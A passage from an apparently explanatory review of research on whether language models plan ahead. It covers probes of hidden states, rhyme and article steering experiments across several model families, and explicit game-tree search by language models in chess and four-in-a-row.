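The states at the break therefore give about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do, and they mostly reveal its subject. Another language model rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least in a related general area, compared with 4% for the blank context. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original. The copying method's paragraphs were in a related area less often (43%) but shared such details more often (15%). Even when the model had all the preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, the result shared such details only 79% of the time.

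A paragraph about whales is usually followed by another about whales, so much of this success could come from the current topic. The blank context contains no information about the topic, so it is a weak comparison for the linear map. Pochinkov and colleagues accept that a complex enough probe might infer a plan from such correlations even when the model has no plan.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the topic partway through the text. Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. The researchers copied hidden states from the tokens around the break, generated text from them, and measured how closely that text resembled the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

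They take this as moderate evidence that the model works mainly on its current paragraph and prepares little of the next one. But their decoder may exaggerate the effect, because it has the model continue from the copied state, and the natural continuation from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain is more text about blockchain. The model could already have information about the second topic that this method doesn't detect.

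They also tried to decode an outline of the entire response from the states at the end of the prompt. The general subject matched at least slightly in 61% of cases, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. Either a model this small doesn't plan whole responses in detail, or a linear map can't decode the plan.

### Continuations the model doesn't write

All these decoders look for the text that the model goes on to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) also examines whether the hidden states retain information about correct continuations that the model doesn't write. In a path-finding task, for example, two routes may lead to the goal, but the model writes only one.

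To avoid training a probe on the answer, they compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. The measure is mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over all pairs of codes

Suppose each code takes two values equally often. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80% of the time, it is 0.28 bits, and if they are independent, it is zero.

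The states before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one when the task required a longer horizon, but in text governed by local grammar, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. Training a model to predict several tokens at once extended the horizon only modestly. The states also retained information about correct continuations that the model did not use, and how much they retained varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

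Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare mutual information values only within one setting and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning. Earlier and later states both depend on the same text, so they can share information without planning. The difference in horizon between tasks is more informative, since a model that always focused on the next token wouldn't adjust its horizon to the task. The information about unused continuations is harder to interpret, because a prompt that lists every connection in a graph already contains all the valid routes.

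Sion ran experiments on this difficulty. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 was given rules describing a small graph in which actions A and B start separate paths, and it answered with the letter of the better action. Sion used a probe on the hidden state just before the answer to try to identify a state on the path that the model was about to reject.

The probe's first target was the last state on the rejected path. This state always had the lowest reward listed in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing numbers. Sion changed the target to the second state on the path and tested the probe on 293 pairs of graphs, counting a success only when it was right about both graphs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs, while random guessing among the six candidates would succeed on 2.8%. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no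 hidden states, succeeded on 19.5%.

Further tests suggested that the probe was at fault, since it also failed to identify states that the prompt named explicitly. An improved probe, which represented each candidate by the model's own hidden state as it read that candidate's label, raised the score to about 69%. But each graph had only two states at the second step, one on each path. A decoder that found the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one scored 82%, so the probe's success didn't require any information specific to the rejected path.

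The final design blocked this shortcut. The rejected path now had two continuations, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end, and the continuation that led to the reward differed between the two graphs in a pair. The model's answer and the representations of both candidates were the same in both graphs. A decoder with access only to these would give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right only half the time.

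The probe, which also read the state before the answer, was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than 50% (p = 0.18). It did much better on the chosen path, where it identified one state among 12 candidates with 88.6% accuracy and the rewarded continuation with 75.6% accuracy. So the probe could read information of this general kind.

Accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3% when the prompt gave the rules that distinguished the two graphs before the candidates' labels. In that order, the model could record which continuation led to the reward as it read the labels. The result is more consistent with the model storing this relation earlier than with computing it when it has to choose, but Sion notes that the state before the answer may also contribute.

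The scoring could also have caused errors. Sion had planned to count pairs in which both answers were right and to treat 25% as chance. But the correct candidate switches between the two graphs, so a decoder with no information about the correct answer will get both right half the time if it switches its answer too. Simulations revealed the mistake before the data were collected, and the final test scored each graph separately.

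These last experiments show how much apparent evidence that a model represents rejected alternatives can come from the prompt, the chosen answer and the way the candidates are represented. They were exploratory and used one model on one kind of puzzle, so they don't show that language models never represent rejected alternatives. They also don't contradict Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who studied other tasks and models.

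### Will the answer be right?

The closest thing to a value network for a language model is a probe that predicts, before the model writes an answer, whether the answer will be correct. Ideally, the probe outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly when it writes in its usual way. This probability can differ between models for the same question, just as the value of a Go position depends on the policy that plays it out.

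Dong and colleagues trained such probes on medical exam questions and on school science questions. The model had to write an analysis before choosing an option, so the first word of the response didn't reveal the result. They labelled each question by whether a single response was right or wrong, with the model always picking its most probable token. They suggest averaging over about ten sampled responses in future work. They balanced the data so that always predicting "correct" would do no better than chance.

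The probes beat chance, including when they were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. About eight hidden units were enough, and nearly every layer after the first few contained the information.

The probe may be detecting a property of the question rather than of the coming answer. Suppose a model gets 75% of anatomy questions right but only 25% of pharmacology questions, and the test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject can predict a right answer for every anatomy question and a wrong one for every pharmacology question, and it will be correct 75% of the time. The early appearance of the signal fits this explanation, since a model can identify a question's subject long before it works out the answer. It would also fit stored information about which subjects the model does well in, which would be useful to learn about the model but wouldn't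 involve lookahead.

One way to distinguish these explanations would be to test a probe on questions that two models answer differently. If a probe on the first model's states predicts that model's mistakes better than the second model's, it must be using more than the general difficulty of the question. If it still works on questions from a single narrow subject, broad knowledge of the subject can't fully explain its success.

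Sion found a signal closer to the values of separate moves. Just before Gemma answered, linear probes could predict its choice almost perfectly and the reward gap with a score of about 0.93. Comparing the two actions would require something like this gap. But the prompt listed the rewards, so the probe, rather than Gemma, may have combined them.

AlphaGo's search uses the value network's output to choose moves, whereas a language model may not use the prediction of correctness that a researcher reads from its hidden states. Dong and colleagues leave open whether any of the states they decoded influence the response. Finding out requires changing those states, as researchers have done in studies of planned rhymes.

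## Experiments that change a language model's planned words

If a language model picks a rhyme before it writes the line, changing its representation of that rhyme should change both the end of the line and the words that lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

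The researchers asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced much of Haiku's choice of "rabbit" to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, with sound and topic combining to produce the word only at the end of the line. They worked with features, which are learned components that become active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. The end of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which appears in the prompt.

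When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, "green" became a likely last word, although it doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". Without "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison, which a habit doesn't need. Both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was", so in this example the planned word first affects the line three words before the rhyme.

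In other poems the whole line changed. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the added word ("rabbit" or "green") 70% of the time. Some of the resulting lines are forced, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

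The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a target that someone else supplies, not how often it sets one for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may improvise in the other half, or their tools may have missed the features.

### What the replacement model leaves out

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. They used it to draw a graph of how the features influence each other and the output on a given prompt.

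The replacement only approximates Haiku. The researchers add error terms to make up the difference on each prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. The researchers also copy Haiku's attention patterns instead of explaining them, so the graph can't show why Haiku moves information from the end of one line to the end of the next when it writes rhymes.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They put the most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as those in the rhyme experiments.

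The researchers' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

### Planning for a single word

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on this experiment. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku met the definition's two conditions because it changed the rhyming word (forward planning) and removed the comparison that led up to it (backward planning).

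They then looked for the simplest tasks that require both:

| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *an* | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| *is* or *are* | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| *el* or *la* (Spanish) | The marine animal with eight tentacles is | el | pulpo (octopus) |

The tests covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five chose correctly in more than 80% of cases that needed "a", the more common article, but the two smallest always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model also chose correctly in more than 80% of cases that needed "an".

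The smaller models could often produce the right word but failed to use it to choose the word before it. Given the correct article, even the smallest were moderately accurate at naming the intended noun. On the second task, small models counted correctly but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where it had been wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't make "an" more likely.

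An "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, which made the effect much weaker. So the planned word acts largely through other features that favour one article. The model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, but the interventions also worked for "is 1", where this explanation is much less plausible.

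Results were weaker on the Spanish task. No model was right in more than about 60% of the cases that needed "la", and interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. They suspect that models learn to plan for common cases first because doing so reduces the training loss most.

### Decoding a word that the model doesn't use

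Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether successful decoding implies forward planning by repeating Dong and colleagues' experiment on predicting a story's new animal. On Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

They then replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these states determined the animal, the story should contain that other animal. It did less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

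The model could still read the earlier tokens of the original prompt, so it may have recovered the original animal from those. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, but it shows that the states the probe read had little control over the choice of animal. The stories also gave no sign of backward planning. One introduces "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

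### Rhymes without preparation

For a longer-range test, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model usually plans little, and the rhyme has little effect on how it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon.

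The researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows that they plan ahead, at least for the sound.

The steering also changed the middle of the line, but that alone isn't backward planning, because the new words have to suit the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words in the middle hadn't made it any easier to reach.

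They did find signs of shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for a word like "night" was active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". Activating such features during simple children's stories sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "had a recurring dream".

### Testing one token at a time

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests whether a model is planning at each token it writes. For the model to count as planning, a feature must favour a particular later token, and subtracting that feature must change the next token, change something between the next token and the later one, and make the later token disappear.

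The study applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion ("had to grab", "must") were active, but features favouring "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, which the study calls improvisation.

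The researchers also tested 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. They set aside cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. After "sorted(marks", the model wrote a comma because it still had to specify which element to sort by. A feature favouring "1" was already active at that point, eight tokens before the digit appeared. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

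This example is weaker evidence of planning than it appears, because the three required effects partly depend on one another. When a closing bracket replaces the comma, the rest of the program has to change, so the "1" disappears too. The case for planning therefore depends largely on whether the feature represents the later token. The researchers report that some features passed even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was relevant.

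Another of the study's examples is doubtful. The model writes a formula for the *n*th tetrahedral number that includes "(n+2)", and the study traces the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by the prompt format, "find" comes before the words that say what to find. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "find" can't contain a plan for that formula. The feature at "find" may well affect the output, but for some other reason.

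### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method that works on many models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean hidden state for "-ight" lines − mean hidden state for "-ing" lines)

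They computed both means at the same layer and position, using 85 lines per rhyme, and added the vector to one token of a new line. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. The clear exceptions were two small models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

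To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. One of the shortened lines was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, it should often produce a word with the same rhyme without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines. The topic of the first line can't explain this, because steering left that line unchanged.

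The researchers ran a similar experiment with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". Steering the model towards "whale" at the end of the question made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it had written the noun. The effect appeared in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters or below.

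Steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than this suggests. A program could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, then look back at the first line for the sound to match. Changing its stored version of "wing" would change its rhyme even without planning. Only the gap-filling test shows that the rhyme affects earlier words, and it doesn't show how early the effect begins.

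In Gemma 2, planning often begins late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. Replacing only those heads' outputs with their steered versions reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads contributed significantly at only a few positions, usually near the end of the line, much like the mechanism in Qwen-3.

### Rhyme information that most models ignore

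At the line break, a model has read the first line but written none of the second. *Where's the Plan?* compares what researchers can decode at that point with what the model uses. It covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

Probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted the final rhyme better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear difference. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

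The study then tested the same position with activation patching. For example, it took hidden states from a line ending in "fear" and inserted them into a run where the same line ended in "fright". The patch succeeded if the next line rhymed with "fear".

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

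(These patches replaced every layer at once.)

In the other 11 models, patching the line break worked at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B had what the study calls a causally active planning site there. The others relied on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. A model can therefore copy the rhyme sound to the line break without using it later.

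In Gemma-3-27B, the information that affects the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of runs, compared with 63% for the best patch of the full hidden state at a single layer.

The patching results come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the difference between 67% and 1% is too large for that uncertainty to matter much, and a larger steering experiment gave the same result for these three models. Each prompt included the first few words of the second line, and the study measured only the final rhyme, so it shows forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but does not test backward planning.

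### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "planning" for different results:

| Study | What the researchers change | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A particular word | A new last word, and wording that leads to it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyming sound | A new rhyme, and wording that makes it easier to reach |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | A particular later token | A different next token, different text in between, and no later token |
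| Maar and colleagues | A rhyming sound | A new rhyme, and wording that suggests it without the first line |
| *Where's the Plan?* | The whole hidden state at one position | A new rhyme |

The biggest apparent conflict is mostly about how to interpret similar measurements. Maar and colleagues find planning everywhere, while *Where's the Plan?* finds an active site in one model. Both can change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line in nearly every model they test, and by intervening at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues count the last word as a place where a model can hold a plan, but *Where's the Plan?* treats it as the model's memory of a word it has already read.

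This disagreement is about definitions, and the stricter definition seems better for deciding whether a model represents the future. A stored "-ight" sound limits how the next line can end, but it is also information about the previous line. Even the site in Gemma-3-27B may hold only a sound copied from that line. Haiku's "rabbit" features are stronger evidence because the word "rabbit" does not appear in the prompt.

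Different definitions of planning also explain part of the gap between small models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* requires a feature for a specific word, so it classifies Gemma-2-2B as improvising on the carrot couplet. Maar and colleagues might have counted the model's sound features as planning.

The conflicting results on backward planning come mainly from differences in method, since both studies tested Qwen models. Maar and colleagues delete the first line before filling the gap, so any hint in the remaining words can affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering, which pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme and could hide a small effect of the wording. Their feature search also misses some rhyme features. However, a hint in just the last two or three words is enough to pass Maar and colleagues' gap-filling test. Both results fit a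 model that prepares a rhyme weakly and late.

Results also depend on the task. Choosing "an" requires anticipating the word after it, and the same Qwen-3 model that does this well shows little preparation for a rhyme. The two experiments on "a" and "an" also use different tests. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a model reliably picks the right article, while Maar and colleagues test whether steering shifts the choice. A model with a weak planning mechanism can fail the first test but pass the second.

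Scale has a clear effect within a model family when the task stays the same, as the article results for Qwen-3 show. But scale doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the line break, but patching there failed in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Some aspect of architecture or training must also matter, but neither study identifies it.

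### How far ahead, and how many futures

The longest plans in these experiments cover about one line of verse. "Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break in Haiku's couplet, and rhymes in *Where's the Plan?* come an average of eight tokens after the line break. In the sorting program, the "1" also comes eight tokens after the comma. The article tasks involve planning only the word after the next one. None of these studies shows a model planning a paragraph or a whole argument in its hidden states.

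A model may also represent a planned word before that word affects what it writes. Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break, but the next three words it wrote would have fit a line ending in "habit" equally well. When researchers added "green" as the target, some lines changed from the first word, which shows that a planned word can affect the line earlier, but only for a target that they had added.

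Haiku's couplet is also the best evidence that a language model represents several possible futures. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and suppressing one led the model to write the other. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* reports a similar result for the base version of Gemma-2-2B. While writing the tetrahedral formula, the model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula.

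None of these studies shows that the model chooses between candidate words by comparing the text each would lead to. The prompt could just activate one word more strongly than the other. For instance, carrots are associated with rabbits, and that association could favour "rabbit" without Haiku evaluating either possible line. Suppressing "rabbit" removes it as a candidate but doesn't show why the model preferred it.

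None of these studies found a separate signal for how good each finished line would be. An experiment would have to change such a signal to test whether the model compares possible lines.

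## Language models that search explicitly

Developers can give a language model explicit lookahead by making it generate possible futures before it commits to a move or a word. There are three main ways to do this:

| Method | What the system generates | What evaluates it | How the result reaches the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside search | Moves and the positions they lead to | The model, called once per new position | A separate program combines the values and picks a move |
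| Written search | Moves, replies and judgements, as text | The model, as it writes | The model reads its own text before it answers |
| Latent lookahead | Hidden states that stand for the next few tokens | Nothing separate | The model attends to those states before it outputs a token |

### A model that has learned the rules

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one transformer to perform every function that an AlphaZero-style search requires. Their multi-action-value model, or MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models. They trained it only on games written as text, so it can't hold a conversation. It plays chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions.

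Given a board and a move, MAV writes out the resulting board, so it serves as a world model in place of the game's rules. In the same call, it then lists legal moves in order of preference, as a policy would, and estimates each one's chance of winning, as a value network would.

The chess values come from Stockfish, which measures an advantage *c* in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this into a chance of winning:

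chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn (*c* = 100) becomes 59%, and three pawns become 75%. MAV assigns a probability to each of 64 buckets that divide the range from 0 to 100%. For one risky bishop sacrifice, it spread the probability over losing, level and winning buckets. This spread shows uncertainty about the evaluation but contains no line of play.

MAV rarely gets the rules of chess wrong. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play, it wrote the correct new board 99.6% of the time.

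Without search, MAV reached a chess rating of 2923. It still outputs a value for every legal move, token by token, so it resembles the earlier "value network only" players more than a policy network that picks a move in one pass.

### Search run by an outside program

To add search, Schultz and colleagues put MAV inside an MCTS program. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program gives MAV the previous board and the move. MAV writes the new board, its legal moves and their values. The program takes the highest of these values as the value of the position, and calculates each move's prior as

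P = (1 − ε) × (softmax over the values of the best *k* moves) + ε / (number of legal moves)

The last term gives even unpromising moves a small chance of being explored. If MAV's output doesn't fit the required format, the program gives the position a value of minus infinity and never returns to it. The chess search doesn't use a game engine, so the model supplies both the possible futures and their evaluations, and the program decides which futures to explore.

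| Chess player | Elo |
|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2923 |
| MAV with 100 simulations | 2988 |
| MAV with 500 simulations | 3131 |
| MAV with 1,000 simulations | 3157 |
| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level, 2 seconds per move | 3474 |

The largest search added 286 points. In Connect Four, 100 simulations were enough to add 244.

The chess ratings use a scale for fast games. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings for MAV with search are not accurate, because it is too slow to play at that speed. The scale also gives higher ratings than DeepMind's own tournament, where DeepMind's searchless transformer was rated 2299, compared with 2926 on the fast-game scale.

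### Search written out as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of MAV to write out the search. The prompt specifies a breadth (how many moves to try at each position) and a depth (how many plies to extend them). The model writes its initial values, then the board after each of its top moves, then the values of the replies, and so on. Finally, it applies the minimax rule back up the tree and names a move.

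Suppose the model initially gives moves A, B and C winning chances of 60%, 55% and 50%. It then writes out the position after each move and, assuming the opponent's best reply, revises the chances to 35%, 50% and 80%. C now has the highest chance, although it started with the lowest. In a similar published example, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after extending its top three moves by one ply, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

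The model learned this from example trees in which Stockfish had evaluated the positions. Its rating rose steadily as it wrote larger trees, up to a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. Schultz and colleagues show these ratings only on a graph. In the rated games, they stopped play once one side was the equivalent of 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

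A tree of this size covers only 20 positions beyond the current one, while the outside search runs hundreds or thousands of simulations. The MCTS program also always picks its move from the search statistics, whereas a model can write a tree and then pick a move without using it. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, but that doesn't prove that the final move depends on the tree.

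### Why this is harder with ordinary text

AlphaGo's search is harder to apply to open-ended text. Jang's explanation of the algorithm on the Dwarkesh Podcast shows how much it relies on the rules of Go.

A Go program can always find out who won. Jang points out that human players end a game by agreeing on who controls each area, and play on if they disagree. Programs use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position. Most text has no such rule. For example, there is no set procedure for deciding whether a piece of advice is good. Software can check some finished answers, such as computer programs and formal proofs, but a search also needs values for unfinished ones. MAV learned its values from game engines, but Schultz and colleagues call the design of good value functions for general conversation an open question.

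Go also offers fewer choices than language. An empty board has 361 possible moves, so AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations come to more than four per move. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same number of simulations would come to one for every 31 tokens. A language model's probabilities rule out most of these tokens, but many of the rest just begin different wordings of the same idea. In Go, as Jang explains, a search can merge different orders of the same moves when they lead to the same position. Two wordings of the same argument are still different texts, so a search could waste many of its simulations on paraphrases.

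The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises a related difference in training that he and Jang discussed. In basic reinforcement learning, a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens and then receive one reward, with nothing to show which tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo's search gives the network a separate target for every move, but those targets are only useful if the search has good value estimates, which are hard to get for open-ended text.

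Feng and colleagues, whom Schultz and colleagues cite, are more optimistic. They hold that AlphaZero-like tree search can guide both the training of language models and the text they produce. Schultz and colleagues also mention Tree of Thought, in which an outside program searches over whole reasoning steps. Larger steps mean fewer decisions during the search, but the program still needs some way to judge an unfinished answer.

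### Search trees in ordinary reasoning

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, often including possible moves and replies. They learned to do this without a prescribed tree format like MAV's. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this written lookahead determines the move the model chooses.

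The researchers used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4×9 board. The game is less common online than chess, so models have less chance to rely on remembered games. In a tournament between 27 models, 14 showed their complete reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,696 traces. Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. A person also converted 140 of the traces, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases.

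Models that wrote larger trees won more games. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also improved when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to high. But the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.8 plies, compared with the 4 to 6 plies earlier research estimated for human players. Once the researchers controlled for breadth (the number of first moves considered), depth did not significantly predict win rate (p = 0.82), while breadth remained significant (p = 0.0025).

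The comparison with humans is approximate. The human search depths come from fitting a model to people's moves, while the language models' depths come from their written output, which leaves out any lookahead in their hidden states. The regression also covers only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly tended to search more deeply, so the effects of breadth and depth are hard to separate.

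### Which parts of the tree matter?

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the written tree. They scored positions with a simple formula *h* that counts features such as two or three pieces in a row, and compared several ways of using those scores. A "full-tree" player applies minimax to the whole tree. A "myopic" player scores the position after each first move and ignores everything deeper. A third player mixes the two:

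V = (1 − γ) × h + γ × (best value among the next positions for the player to move)

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces this to −4. Move B scores 3, which falls to 2 after the best reply. With γ = 0, the player chooses A, and with γ = 1 it chooses B. The switch happens at γ = 0.25, where both moves are worth 2.75.

The researchers fitted γ to each language model's moves and got a value near zero every time. The myopic player also predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree player did. When only one of the two predicted correctly, it was the myopic player 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times.

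"Myopic" is slightly misleading, because the formula counts threats. If it is the opponent's turn and they have three in a row with an open square beside them, a score based on that pattern can reflect a loss one ply later. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games. They may therefore use a little lookahead, learned as a pattern, even if they ignore most of the lookahead they write out.

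Chen and colleagues tested the role of the text directly in three models. They deleted paragraphs from the reasoning, had the model choose again, and counted how often the move changed:

| Text removed | Moves changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the analysis of the largest rejected option | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
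| The same, but keeping paragraphs about the first ply | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the decision, so the written reasoning does affect which move the model chooses. But restoring only the paragraphs about the first ply brought back the original move in nearly every case, and restoring the deeper paragraphs as well made almost no further difference.

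This is good evidence that the models don't need to reread the deeper analysis when they choose, but it doesn't rule out that the analysis helped earlier. A paragraph that mentions only the first move could contain a conclusion from deeper lines, such as "this move wins", so keeping that paragraph would preserve the result of the deeper analysis. The model can also redo some of the missing analysis in its hidden states. Even with all the analysis of the chosen move removed, the models played the same move in 40% to 68% of turns.

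The contrast with MAV may come from training. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV on trees in which deeper values determined the answer, whereas reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for a correct final answer, whether or not the model used everything it wrote. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for using their deeper analysis. But the MAV experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from depth, since larger trees can also contain more first moves.

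### False boards and good moves

In tic-tac-toe, researchers can check both the move and the reasoning exactly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to find the best move. The strongest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 8% to about 76% accuracy. It was about as accurate on positions it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

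The model sometimes wrote plans several plies long that contained false statements about the board. Here is one of the positions, with O to move:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | O | O | X |
| **Centre** | X | X | empty |
| **Bottom** | empty | O | X |

The model planned to take the empty square in the centre row, expecting that X would then have to block in the middle of the board and O would force a win. But X already occupied the middle square, and the model also miscounted the pieces. Nagar and Tan report that its move was still optimal.

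That is less impressive than it sounds, because X threatens to win on both empty squares and O can block only one, so both of O's legal moves lose and count as optimal. In the second example, the model wrote that the board had one empty square when it had six. Its move was again optimal, but four of the six legal moves hold the draw, so a random move would be optimal two thirds of the time.

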